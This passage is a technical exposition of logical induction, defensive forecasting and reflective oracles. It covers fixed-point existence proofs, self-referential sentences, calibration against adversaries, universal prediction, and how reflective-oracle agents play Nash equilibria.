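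Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend who owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. As with Alice's promotion, being confident either way makes you wrong. The only stable response is a probability so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it as below 80%.

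The claim "today's price of χₙ is below p" is equivalent to χₙ, so its price is also close to p. With p = 0.8, a logical inductor can be almost certain that today's price of χₙ is between 0.79 and 0.81, yet assign only about 0.8 probability to the price being below 0.8. The valuation of Christiano and colleagues was similarly uncertain about an infinitesimal difference. Here the difference is an ordinary number, but too small for any efficient continuous trader to profit from.

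Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that, for any efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences, the average price and the fraction of true sentences come arbitrarily close to each other infinitely often. With p = 0.8, the fraction of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ, which is the fraction priced below p, therefore keeps returning to about 80%, and if it converges, its limit is 80%. The algorithm is deterministic, but in this respect its prices behave like a coin that lands on "below" four times out of five.

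It matters that χₙ refers to the price on a particular day, because a similar sentence about the limiting price may never be settled. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "the price of L converges to a number below 1/2". If the theory proved L, the price would converge to 1 and L would be false. If it refuted L, the price would converge to 0 and L would be true. A theory that proves only truths therefore leaves L undecided, like Gödel's sentence, and the deductive process never settles shares of L.

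### Trust in later prices

A reasoner should usually trust its later beliefs, because it will have seen more proofs by then. If it learns that it will later give φ a probability above 80%, it should give φ at least about 80% now. Garrabrant and colleagues' self-trust theorem makes this precise, but replaces the sharp condition "above 80%" with a continuous ramp.

Let φ₁, φ₂, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, and let f(n) be a day after day n. Let I be 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most p, 1 if it is above p + δ, and a fraction in between. Write [φₙ] for the truth value of φₙ, 1 or 0, and Eₙ for the expected value according to the prices of day n. Then, up to an error that vanishes as n grows,

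Eₙ([φₙ] · I) ≥ p · Eₙ(I).

If Eₙ(I) is not close to 0, dividing by it shows roughly that the current probability of φₙ, given that the later price is above p, is at least p.

The proof first replaces the truth value with the later price, using the approximation Eₙ([φₙ] · I) ≈ Eₙ(later price · I). The approximation holds for any weight I that depends continuously on the later prices, because traders can use such a weight to set the size of an order. Then, wherever I is not 0, the later price is above p, so the later price times I is at least p times I.

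The first step fails if the condition is sharp. Let p = 0.8, let φₙ be the paradoxical sentence for day f(n), and let J be 1 if the price of φₙ on that day is at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 exactly when φₙ is false, so [φₙ] · J is always 0. On day n, φₙ already has a price of about 0.8, so the probability that J is 1 is about 0.2. With J in place of I, the inequality would read 0 ≥ 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The ramp avoids this contradiction because the price on day f(n) is so close to 0.8 that the expected value of I is about 0, which makes both sides of the inequality about 0.

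### Forecasting against an adversary

Forecasting theory has a version of the same paradox. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. The statistician Philip Dawid imagined weather that works like the threshold program in the first section. It rains if the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so no definite forecast can be calibrated against it.

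According to *Defensive forecasting*, its method, which never lets a continuous bettor gain, would produce forecasts that converge to 50% against Dawid's weather. Neither a continuous bettor nor an observer who measures the forecasts with finite precision can detect that they are miscalibrated. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* traces the continuous version of the method, which is older than its name, to Leonid Levin's work on tests of randomness in the 1970s.

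For yes-or-no events, the forecasts are easy to compute. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) defines a function S(p) that sums the past errors (outcome minus forecast), usually with more weight on days when the forecast was close to p. If S(1) ≥ 0, the forecaster announces 1. If S(0) ≤ 0, the forecaster announces 0. Otherwise S changes sign between 0 and 1, and repeatedly halving the interval finds a p with S(p) = 0. Whatever the outcome, the new error doesn't reinforce the old ones. *Defensive forecasting* reports a test of a version with ten halvings per forecast on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began, and later rose towards 1 after a pause around 0.5.

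If all past errors have equal weight, S doesn't depend on p. Perdomo and Recht show that a forecaster who starts with 0 then repeats the previous day's outcome every day. After T days, the average forecast differs from the average outcome by at most 1/T, which is an excellent score even though the forecasts are of little use. Similarly, a trader who places an order without looking at today's price pushes the price to 0 or 1. Traders have to respond to the current price to keep it at a sensible value in between, so it matters whether their orders change continuously with the price.

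### Randomising instead of finding a fixed point

A forecaster that can randomize its prices can also handle traders with discontinuous strategies. Suppose the market tosses a fair coin against the trader whose strategy jumps at 1/2, and prices φ at 0.499 on heads and 0.500 on tails. The trader buys on heads and sells on tails. If φ is true, the trader gains $0.501 on heads and loses $0.500 on tails. If φ is false, it loses $0.499 on heads and gains $0.500 on tails. Either way, it gains $0.0005 on average, and setting the two prices closer together would reduce this gain further.

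*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* generalises this trick. Its method averages the bettor's rule over nearby forecasts, which makes the rule continuous, and finds a suitable forecast for the averaged rule. It then draws one of the forecasts near that one at random, using the same weights as in the average. The method needs only a tiny amount of randomness, but it still relies on a fixed-point-type theorem.

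Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, separate methods that need a fixed point from methods that don't. Methods that don't need one treat each day as a game between the forecaster and the weather. If the forecaster knew that the probability of rain was q, announcing the nearest value to q on a fine grid would keep the expected damage to the calibration record small. Von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) implies that some random choice of forecasts does as well even if the forecaster has to move first, without knowing q. Linear programming can find this random choice efficiently, whereas fixed points appear to be much harder to compute in general.

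When the only outcomes are rain and no rain, Foster and Hart's forecaster needs to randomise between only two neighbouring forecasts. Suppose it announced 40% on 20 days and it rained on 11 of them, 3 more than the forecast implied. It also announced 50% on 30 days and it rained on 9 of them, 6 fewer than implied. The forecaster now announces 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3, so that the past errors cancel on average (2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 6 = 0).

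The product of the announced forecast's past error and its new error measures the effect of the next day. A negative product means the new error offsets the old ones. The average product is 0.2 whether it rains (2/3 × 3 × 0.6 − 1/3 × 6 × 0.5) or stays dry (−2/3 × 3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 6 × 0.5). A finer grid brings this average closer to zero. Over time, the forecasts pass even the sharp test that no deterministic forecaster can pass.

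Perdomo and Recht reach the same goal by rounding. They first compute a deterministic forecast, and then round it at random to a neighbouring grid point so that its average stays the same. On a grid with steps of 0.05, a forecast of 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. (Their text prints these two probabilities the wrong way round, but their proof requires this order.)

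All these guarantees fail if the weather can depend on the coin toss. In the example, an adversary who sees the announced forecast makes it rain when the forecast is 40% and keeps it dry when the forecast is 50%. The average product is then 2/3 × 3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 6 × 0.5 = 2.2 instead of 0.2. Foster and Hart call forecasts "leaky" if they stay calibrated even when everyone learns them before the event. Their deterministic forecasts have this property, but only for continuous tests, and constructing the forecasts requires a fixed point.

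A sentence about its own price is an example of such a leak. If the market draws its price for χₙ (with p = 1/2) at random from 0.499 and 0.500, the trader with the jump gains $0.501 when the price is 0.499 and $0.500 when it is 0.500, because the truth of χₙ depends on the price drawn. A weather forecaster can often assume that the forecast doesn't affect the rain, but a reasoner with beliefs about its own prices can't assume that those prices don't affect whether the beliefs are true.

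Foster and Hart's work on repeated games also links leaky forecasts to fixed points. All players see the same deterministic forecast c of everyone's strategies, and each plays a nearly best reply that varies continuously with c. Calibration requires c to be close to these replies, β(c), in most rounds, so c is nearly a fixed point of β and the players are close to a Nash equilibrium. Randomised forecasts lead only to correlated equilibria, and only in the average over many rounds. In a correlated equilibrium, the players may act as if they had received coordinated private advice.

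### Is the restriction natural?

The outcome of these contests depends on which side responds to the other. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, proves that for every fixed program that outputs its positions as exact fractions, some computable sequence of prices makes every active position lose. The market program runs the trader's code and moves the price against the trader's position. If the trader holds one share at a price of 100, the price falls to 90 and the trader loses 10. If the trader then shorts one share, the price rises to 99 and the trader loses 9. Conversely, for every fixed price program whose prices always change, some trader profits at every step. Both results hold because the winning program is built after the other is fixed.

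In logical induction, the trader first submits a rule that gives its order at each price, and the market then sets the price with full knowledge of the rule. A discontinuous rule could let the trader profit from a paradoxical sentence at every price, in effect letting it move after the market. If the rule is continuous, there is always a price at which the trader cannot profit.

Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as limited precision, meaning that for every trader, some shift in the prices is too small to affect its behaviour. Computability theory supports this reading if traders receive prices only as better and better approximations. If a program always produces an order from such approximations, and the order depends only on the price, then the rule it computes must be continuous. To compare a price with 1/2, the program would have to wait until the approximations showed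 which side the price was on, and at a price of exactly 1/2 it would wait forever. Svozil describes the same difficulty for a market that receives only approximations of the trader's position, and so may never be able to determine whether that position is zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues require traders to be continuous because prices depend on trades and trades on prices. Limited computing power justifies considering only efficient traders, but it doesn't justify excluding those whose trades jump when a price crosses a threshold, because a logical inductor's prices are exact fractions, which a program can compare almost instantly. Garrabrant and colleagues call their list of permitted operations "somewhat arbitrary", and their definition requires more continuity than the existence proof needs. Past prices are already fixed when the market sets today's, so only the response to today's prices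 has to be continuous.

The restriction was thus made to fit the proof, but some such restriction is unavoidable, since traders with jumps would exploit every computable market that prices sentences about itself. Traders also lose little by it, because a ramp can approximate a jump as closely as an efficient program can specify. Only someone who compares the inductor's prices with p exactly could still criticize them. For p = 0.8, that person would find that every χₙ priced below 0.8 on day n was true and every other χₙ was false.

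## How Kakutani's theorem gives a reflective oracle

Logical induction handles sentences that refer to their own price by excluding traders whose orders jump as prices change. With reflective oracles, the required answer still jumps at a threshold, but any answer is allowed exactly at the threshold, so the existence proof uses Kakutani's theorem instead of Brouwer's.

### Machines, queries and reflection

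Fallenstein and colleagues define a probabilistic oracle machine as a program with two extra instructions. One tosses a coin that lands heads with any chosen rational probability. The other queries an oracle O, which returns 1 (yes) or 0 (no). A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a probabilistic oracle machine and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. The question is whether M, run with the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than p.

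The oracle's answers are independent of one another, even if a machine repeats a question. A list of the probabilities that O answers yes, one for each pair (M, p), therefore describes O completely.

The pair (M, p) counts as a query if M, run with O, halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1. The oracle O is reflective if, for every query (M, p),

- O always answers yes if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p,
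- O always answers no if M outputs 1 with probability less than p.

If the probability equals p, the definition doesn't restrict the answer.

A program with such an oracle can find M's probability to any accuracy. It queries the oracle at the threshold 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries confine the probability to an interval of length 1/1024. But the program can't determine whether the probability is exactly 1/2, because either answer at the threshold 1/2 is compatible with that value. The threshold program in the first section, for which no announced probability was correct, relied on such an exact comparison.

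### The liar machine

Let L be a machine that queries the oracle O on whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and then outputs the opposite answer, 1 − O(L, p). If the oracle returns 1 with probability q, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

The first section showed that the oracle must answer with a fair coin when p = 1/2. The same argument works for every threshold and gives 1 − q = p, so for p = 0.9 the oracle must answer yes one time in ten. The oracle's answer to a question about L is random only when the question uses exactly the threshold p. If L uses p = 1/2, the oracle always answers yes to a question about L with threshold 0.49, and always answers no with threshold 0.51.

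The probability of a yes can also be irrational. Suppose a machine queries the oracle twice on whether the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and outputs 1 if both answers are no and 0 otherwise. Because the answers are independent, it outputs 1 with probability (1 − q)², where q is the probability of a yes. By the same reasoning, (1 − q)² = 1/2, so q = 1 − √(1/2), or about 0.293.

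### Why the proof tracks outputs as well as answers

One equation is enough for each of these machines, but a reflective oracle has to satisfy the conditions for all machines at once. An obvious approach is to start from the oracle's answer probabilities, work out how likely each machine is to output 1, and then see which answers the definition allows. But if a machine may run forever, its output probability can jump as the oracle's probabilities change.

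Let W be a machine that queries the oracle about whether W outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. W outputs 1 if the answer is no and starts again if the answer is yes. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes. If q is below 1, the oracle eventually answers no, so W outputs 1 with probability 1. If q equals 1, W never outputs anything. The probability that W outputs 1 therefore drops from 1 to 0 at q = 1.

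No oracle could report this probability correctly if running forever counted as not outputting 1. For any q below 1, the oracle would always have to answer yes, and for q = 1 it would always have to answer no. The definition of a query avoids this contradiction because if the oracle always answers yes, W doesn't halt, so the question isn't a query and the oracle may keep answering yes.

Fallenstein and colleagues deal with such jumps by treating the output probabilities as unknowns too. A point in their space is a pair of functions (query, eval), where query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers yes to (M, p), and eval(M) is a candidate for the probability that M outputs 1. Both functions take values in [0, 1], so the pair amounts to an infinite list of numbers in that interval.

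The contents of a machine's memory count as part of the machine, so M becomes a different machine N after one step of computation. This makes it possible to compare eval(M) with eval(N) without running either machine to the end.

The correspondence f assigns to each pair (query, eval) the set of all pairs (query′, eval′) that obey the following rules. The rules for query′ compare eval(M) with the threshold:

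- If eval(M) > p, then query′(M, p) = 1.
- If eval(M) < p, then query′(M, p) = 0.
- If eval(M) = p, then query′(M, p) can be any number in [0, 1].

The rule for eval′(M) depends on what M does in its next step:

- If M performs an ordinary computation and becomes N, then eval′(M) = eval(N).
- If M tosses a coin and becomes N with probability r and N′ otherwise, then eval′(M) = r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′).
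- If M halts, then eval′(M) is 1 if the output is 1, 0 if the output is 0, and any number in [0, 1] if the output is anything else.
- If M asks the oracle about (M′, p) and becomes N after a no and N′ after a yes, then eval′(M) = (1 − q) · eval(N) + q · eval(N′), where q = query(M′, p).

At a fixed point, (query, eval) is one of the pairs that f assigns to it, so the rules hold with the same two functions on both sides. For the liar machine with threshold 1/2, this means eval(L) = (1 − q) · 1 + q · 0 = 1 − q, and q = 1/2 is then the only value that satisfies the rules for query.

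For W, the equation is eval(W) = (1 − q) · 1 + q · eval(W). If q is below 1, the solution is eval(W) = 1. This is above the threshold of 1/2, so the rules for query require q = 1, which is a contradiction. If q = 1, the equation becomes eval(W) = eval(W), which any number satisfies, and the rules for query allow q = 1 as long as eval(W) is at least 1/2. So q must be 1, which means the oracle always answers yes and W runs forever.

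### Why the threshold needs a correspondence

As eval(M) rises past p, query′(M, p) jumps from 0 to 1, which no continuous function can do.

An oracle without thresholds can do with Brouwer's theorem. A commenter on a forum post in which Fallenstein presented an earlier version described an oracle that takes only a machine M and returns a random digit with the same distribution as M's output. Let O(M) be the probability that this digit is 1. If M's next step is to ask about X, and M becomes N after a 0 and N′ after a 1, the update rule is

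new O(M) = (1 − O(X)) · O(N) + O(X) · O(N′).

This is a continuous function of three coordinates, and the rules for the other kinds of step are continuous too. Tychonoff's extension of Brouwer's theorem to infinitely many dimensions therefore gives a fixed point. A liar machine L that outputs the opposite of the digit it receives about itself has O(L) = 1 − O(L), so O(L) is again 1/2.

A program with this oracle gets samples instead of comparisons. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.501, a majority of 100 samples will be 1s only about half the time, whereas a reflective oracle reliably answers yes to (M, 1/2) on the first query. An agent must make such comparisons to choose the better of two actions, however small the difference. The commenter conceded that the sampling oracle is harder to use with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, unless one limits how complex the agent's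 world can be.

### Checking the conditions of the theorem

The set of all pairs (query, eval) is an infinite product of intervals, so it is convex and, in the product topology, compact.

Each rule restricts one coordinate of the new pair, either to a single number or to the interval [0, 1], and exactly one rule applies to each coordinate. The rules therefore can't conflict, so f always assigns a non-empty set. This set is a product of single points and intervals, so it is convex.

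To show that f has a closed graph, let (queryₙ, evalₙ) converge to (query, eval). For each n, let (query′ₙ, eval′ₙ) be a pair that f assigns to (queryₙ, evalₙ), and let these pairs converge to (query′, eval′). We need to show that (query′, eval′) obeys the rules for (query, eval).

- The rules for eval′ are equations that use only addition and multiplication of finitely many coordinates, so they also hold in the limit. Where a machine halts with some other output, any limit is allowed.
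- If eval(M) > p, then evalₙ(M) > p from some n on. From then on query′ₙ(M, p) = 1, so query′(M, p) = 1. The argument for eval(M) < p is the same with 0 in place of 1.
- If eval(M) = p, the numbers evalₙ(M) may approach p from above, with answers of 1, or from below, with answers of 0. The rules allow both limits.

Strict inequalities serve the same purpose here as in the 2013 proof about the probability of truth. The map f has a fixed point by Fan's theorem.

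Fallenstein and colleagues use sequences to check that the graph is closed, but don't explain why sequences are enough. Wyeth and colleagues add the missing step by noting that there are only countably many coordinates, so a metric defines the topology.

### From the fixed point to the oracle

Given a fixed point (query, eval), let O answer yes to (M, p) with probability query(M, p). To prove that O is reflective, we must show that eval(M) is the actual probability that M outputs 1, at least when M is certain to halt with a 0 or a 1. So far we know only that eval is consistent from one step to the next.

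Let a(M, T) be the probability that M, run with O, outputs 1 within T steps, and let b(M, T) be the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. Induction on T shows that, for every machine M,

a(M, T) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − b(M, T).

For T = 0, M has not output anything, so the claim is 0 ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1. Now suppose that the claim holds for T steps and all machines. If M's next step is a call to the oracle, M becomes N with probability 1 − q and N′ with probability q, and has T steps left. Therefore

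a(M, T + 1) = (1 − q) · a(N, T) + q · a(N′, T) ≤ (1 − q) · eval(N) + q · eval(N′) = eval(M).

The upper bound follows in the same way, and so do both bounds for coin tosses and ordinary steps. If M halts with output 1, eval(M) is 1, and if it halts with output 0, eval(M) is 0, so the bounds hold. If it halts with any other output, a and b are both 0 and the bounds allow any value. The argument works only if the oracle's answers are independent, because q has to be the probability of a yes regardless of its earlier answers.

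As T grows, a(M, T) and b(M, T) approach the probabilities that M ever outputs 1 or 0. In the limit,

P(M outputs 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0).

(Fallenstein and colleagues describe the upper bound for T steps as the probability that M has returned something other than 0, but it must also include the probability that M is still running.) If M is certain to output 0 or 1, the two ends are equal, so eval(M) is the probability that M outputs 1. The rules for query are then the two conditions in the definition of a reflective oracle.

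The proof also works if we fix some answers in advance. A fixed answer restricts a coordinate of query′ to a single number, which preserves convexity and the closed graph. So for any set R of queries and any oracle O, there is an oracle that is reflective on R and agrees with O on all other queries.

### Machines that never halt

If M may run forever, the two bounds leave a range of values for eval(M). Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise enters an endless loop. For the loop, the rules require only that eval stay the same from one step to the next, so its value there can be any x in [0, 1]. Then eval(M) = 0.3 + 0.5x, which lies between 0.3 and 0.8.

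The oracle assigns a fraction x of the missing probability of 0.5 to output 1 and the rest to output 0. With x = 0.4, for example, eval(M) is 0.5, and the oracle answers yes at thresholds below 0.5 and no above it. Wyeth and colleagues call the resulting distribution the completion of M's output distribution.

A yes from the oracle therefore does not show that a machine halts. Let M run some ordinary program and output 1 if the program ends. If the program never ends, eval(M) can still be 1, and the oracle then answers yes at every threshold below 1. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) prove in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that no machine can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. In an earlier version by Fallenstein, the oracle answered no to every question about a machine that might fail to halt with some oracle, and programs could use that oracle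 to test whether an ordinary program halts.

A particular reflective oracle can nevertheless contain the solution to the halting problem. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one can freely choose the completion of a machine that never halts and then extend it to a reflective oracle. For example, the output of a machine that loops on every input can be completed to 1 if the input is a program that halts and to 0 otherwise. Anyone who had this oracle and knew how it was chosen could read off which programs halt. The same method makes every probability distribution over infinite sequences of bits computable with some reflective oracle, but no single oracle works for all of them because there are only countably many machines.

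A program can find the completed probability by binary search, without running M. Wyeth and colleagues show that the search succeeds even if one of its questions gets a random answer. Suppose eval(M) is 1/2. The search's first question, at the threshold 1/2, may then get a random answer. If the answer is yes, the search continues between 1/2 and 1, gets a no at 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, and converges to 1/2 from above. If the answer is no, it converges to 1/2 from below.

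The program can also output 1 with the completed probability, eval(M). It generates a random number u between 0 and 1 digit by digit while narrowing down eval(M), until it has determined which is larger. It outputs 1 if u is below eval(M) and 0 if u is above. It halts with probability 1, even if M never halts.

### Completion and universal prediction

Completion helps with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that averages the forecasts of all programs and gives shorter programs more weight. No program can list exactly those programs that always produce a next bit, so the average has to include programs that get stuck. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that the machines being averaged then cannot compute the forecasts of the best such average. An ordinary, deterministic oracle does not help, because an oracle strong enough to compute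 these forecasts also enlarges the class of hypotheses, and machines with that oracle cannot compute the best predictor for the larger class.

With a reflective oracle, every machine has a completed distribution, and one machine in the class predicts nearly as well as any other. That machine gives every sequence of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other machine gives it. The fraction depends on the other machine but not on the sequence.

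Kusum uses this to show that the predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of the data. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Consider a hypothesis that applies the rule to the even-numbered bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the others. A machine can get those forecasts from the oracle, so the hypothesis belongs to the class, and the predictor can do only a limited amount worse than it over the whole sequence. Since the predictor and the hypothesis differ only on the even-numbered bits, the predictor must learn the rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn it unless one rescales its forecasts to add up to 1.

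### A single step and more than two outputs

Leike and colleagues used a looser definition than the one the proof above satisfies. For the machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.2, they let the oracle answer in any way at every threshold between 0.3 and 0.8, so it could answer no at 0.4 and yes at 0.7. A binary search can then end at different values on different runs, so the completed probability has to be an average over the runs.

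Wyeth and colleagues return to the stricter definition and call such oracles "step reflective oracles". For each machine M there is a number q such that the oracle answers yes at every threshold below q and no at every threshold above it. In Fallenstein and colleagues' construction, q is eval(M).

The stricter definition also extends to machines with more than two possible outputs, such as players with several actions. Each question to the oracle then also specifies an output. Suppose a machine outputs a, b and c with probability 0.2 each and runs forever with probability 0.4. If the oracle could add any part of that 0.4 to each output's probability separately, each probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, and their sum anywhere from 0.6 to 1.8.

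Wyeth and colleagues prevent this by making eval(M) a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, one for each output. With three outputs, these lists are the points of a triangle, as in the proof of Brouwer's theorem. The triangle and its higher-dimensional analogues are compact and convex, so their product is too. The update rules also keep the lists within these shapes, because halting with a valid output gives a corner, and the rules for coin tosses and oracle calls take weighted averages of points already in the shape. The rest of the proof applies to each output separately.

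The players in a game may have different sets of actions, and an agent's actions may differ in kind from its observations. Wyeth and colleagues use one oracle for all these sets, because separate oracles would each have to answer questions about machines that use the others. They give each machine a separate list of completed probabilities for every set of outputs. The probabilities in each list add up to 1, and a question's output symbol determines which list applies.

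### An oracle that reports a universal predictor's forecasts

Completion lets the oracle influence a universal predictor arbitrarily. If programs with a combined weight of 0.1 get stuck before the next bit, the oracle can add that 0.1 to the probability of a 1 or of a 0, regardless of the data or of simplicity. Meulemans and colleagues note that the predictor still converges to correct forecasts in any computable environment. But they regard this arbitrary influence as a departure from the idea of Solomonoff induction, and propose a different oracle, the reflective universal inductor oracle.

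Their oracle answers questions about the predictor instead of about individual machines. Each question is whether ρ(b | h) is greater than p, where h is a sequence of bits, b is a possible next bit, p is a threshold, and ρ is a weighted average over machines that can use the same oracle. As before, the oracle may answer at random if ρ(b | h) equals p. A machine that gets stuck contributes nothing to the forecast, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 may add up to less than 1.

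Without completion, a machine like W is a problem again, because its actual output probability jumps. Meulemans and colleagues therefore limit the number of oracle calls. Before writing each bit, a machine must compute a number N without using the oracle, and it may then call the oracle at most N times. W breaks this rule because it may call the oracle any number of times.

The limit removes the jump because, once the coin tosses are given, at most N yes-or-no answers affect the next bit. The machine can therefore run in only finitely many ways, and the probability of each depends continuously on the oracle's answer probabilities. Averaging over coin tosses and machines preserves continuity. Dividing by ρ(h) to get ρ(b | h) does too, since ρ(h) is never zero because some machine prints h whatever the oracle answers.

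The existence proof again uses the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem to show that a correspondence has a fixed point (query, eval). The proof still needs a correspondence because the answer jumps when ρ(b | h) crosses the threshold p.

Suppose that the bits come from a contrary machine. Before each bit, it queries the oracle on whether the predictor gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, then writes the opposite of the answer. Suppose also that this machine starts with a weight of 0.3, and that the other machines contribute 0.6 to the probability of a 1 and 0.1 to the probability of a 0. The predictor then gives a 1 a probability of at least 0.6 whatever the contrary machine does, so the oracle answers yes and the machine writes 0. Because the contrary machine was certain to write 0, its weight rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

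Now suppose the other machines contribute 0.15 to the probability of a 1 and 0.1 to the probability of a 0. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the predictor's probability of a 1 is 0.75 · (1 − q) + 0.15. By the same argument as for the liar machine, this must equal 1/2, so q is about 0.53. The contrary machine then writes 1 with probability 0.47, close to the forecast of 0.5. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every machine in the class, including the contrary machine, the predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

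This oracle has two limitations that reflective oracles don't have. It is built around one particular choice of weights, so all agents that use it must start from the same beliefs. Because of the limit on calls, agents can plan optimally only a given number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether a given choice of weights determines the predictor uniquely.

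## Reflective oracles, Nash equilibria and the choice among fixed points

Fallenstein and colleagues wanted game players to be ordinary programs. With a reflective oracle, such a program can find its best action in a single query, and several such programs together play a Nash equilibrium. But a game can have several equilibria. The programs play each one with some reflective oracle, and the existence theorem doesn't determine which.

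### Choosing an action with one query

Suppose an agent can take action 0 or action 1, and a program S(a) simulates what would happen if the agent took action a. S may toss coins and query the oracle. A function u gives each outcome a rational utility between 0 and 1. The agent follows causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, so the agent should take the action with the higher expected utility.

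Running S many times and averaging the results may not work, because S may contain another agent that is simulating the first one. Fallenstein and colleagues instead define a machine E that runs S(0) and S(1) and then outputs 1 with probability

(u(S(1)) − u(S(0)) + 1)/2.

E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, and below 1/2 exactly when action 0 does. The agent queries the oracle on (E, 1/2) and uses the answer as its action. For example, suppose action 0 earns $20, with utility 1, and action 1 earns $15, with utility 0.75. E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. If the two actions are equally good, E outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may give either answer.

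An agent with more than two actions compares the first two, then compares the better one with the third, and so on.

### Several agents and Matching Pennies

The simulated world may contain other agents of the same kind. Each agent i then has its own machine Eᵢ, which runs the game with agent i's action fixed at 0 or 1 and the other agents running their real programs. E₁ and E₂ refer to each other without causing an endless loop, because each agent's program makes one query and stops.

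Let xᵢ be the probability that the oracle answers yes to (Eᵢ, 1/2), which is also the probability that agent i takes action 1. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the agents' queries. Both conditions mean that, for every agent i, given the other agents' probabilities, xᵢ is 1 if action 1 is better, 0 if action 0 is better, and any probability if the two actions are equally good.

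In Matching Pennies, the first player wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. Let action 1 be heads, and let the winner receive 1 and the loser 0. Heads earns the first player x₂ on average and tails earns 1 − x₂, so E₁ outputs 1 with probability x₂. Similarly, E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − x₁. If x₂ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to set x₁ to 1, so E₂ would never output 1 and x₂ would be 0. If x₂ were below 1/2, x₁ would be 0 and x₂ would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x₂ = 1/2. Then x₁ must also be 1/2, because otherwise the oracle would have to set x₂ to 0 or 1.

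Neither player's program tosses a coin. The randomness comes from the oracle, and because its answers are independent, so are the players' choices.

Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle. We fix the oracle's answers about the machines Eᵢ at the equilibrium probabilities. As the previous section explained, we can then choose all its other answers so that it is reflective on the remaining queries. It is also reflective on the agents' queries, because the output of each Eᵢ depends only on the answers we fixed.

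### From a game back to an oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues also construct oracles from games. For every finite set of n queries whose machines call the oracle at most B times, and only on queries in the set, they describe a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions. The game's equilibria give answer probabilities that are reflective on the set.

The previous section described a machine that queries the oracle twice about itself, with threshold 1/2, and outputs 1 if both answers are no. For this machine, n = 1 and B = 2, so the game has five players: a main player, two copy players and two auxiliary players. The main player's probability q of choosing 1 is the oracle's probability of answering yes. Choosing 0 earns the main player the threshold, 1/2. Choosing 1 should earn it (1 − q)² on average, the probability that the machine outputs 1.

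The main player's own choice cannot produce this payoff, because its payoff for choosing 1 can't depend on how often it would have chosen 0. The copy players solve this problem by standing in for the two oracle calls, since each independently chooses 1 with the same probability q. The main player's payoff for choosing 1 is 1 if both copies choose 0, and 0 otherwise. At equilibrium, (1 − q)² must equal 1/2, which gives q ≈ 0.293 as before.

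To make each copy use the right probability, the game has it play a variant of Matching Pennies against an auxiliary player. The copy receives 1 if the two choices match. The auxiliary player receives 1 in the following cases:

- it chooses 0, the copy chooses 1 and the main player chooses 0;
- it chooses 1, the copy chooses 0 and the main player chooses 1.

If the copy chooses 1 with probability p, the auxiliary player earns p(1 − q) on average by choosing 0 and (1 − p)q by choosing 1, a difference of p − q. If p were greater than q, the auxiliary player would always choose 0 and the copy would match it, so p would be 0. If p were less than q, both would always choose 1, so p would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so p = q.

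In general, each machine's probability of outputting 1 is a polynomial in the n answer probabilities, with no power higher than B. The game therefore needs B copies of each main player and one auxiliary player per copy, for a total of n + nB + nB players. Nash's theorem guarantees that the game has an equilibrium, so these sets of queries don't require the infinite-dimensional theorem. The method doesn't extend to all queries at once, because the game would need infinitely many players.

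### More than one consistent oracle

Let M be a machine that queries the oracle on (M, 1/2) and outputs the answer. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability q. The oracle is consistent only if q is 0, 1/2 or 1. The value 1/2 is allowed because the oracle may answer at random when M outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. If q were 0.7, for example, M would output 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time.

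A coordination game has the same three solutions. Suppose two players each receive 1 if they choose the same side of a coin and nothing if they don't. Then E₁ outputs 1 with probability x₂, and E₂ with probability x₁. A reflective oracle can make both players choose heads, make both choose tails, or make each choose at random. The players always match in the first two cases, but only half the time in the third.

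### Sharing an oracle as prior coordination

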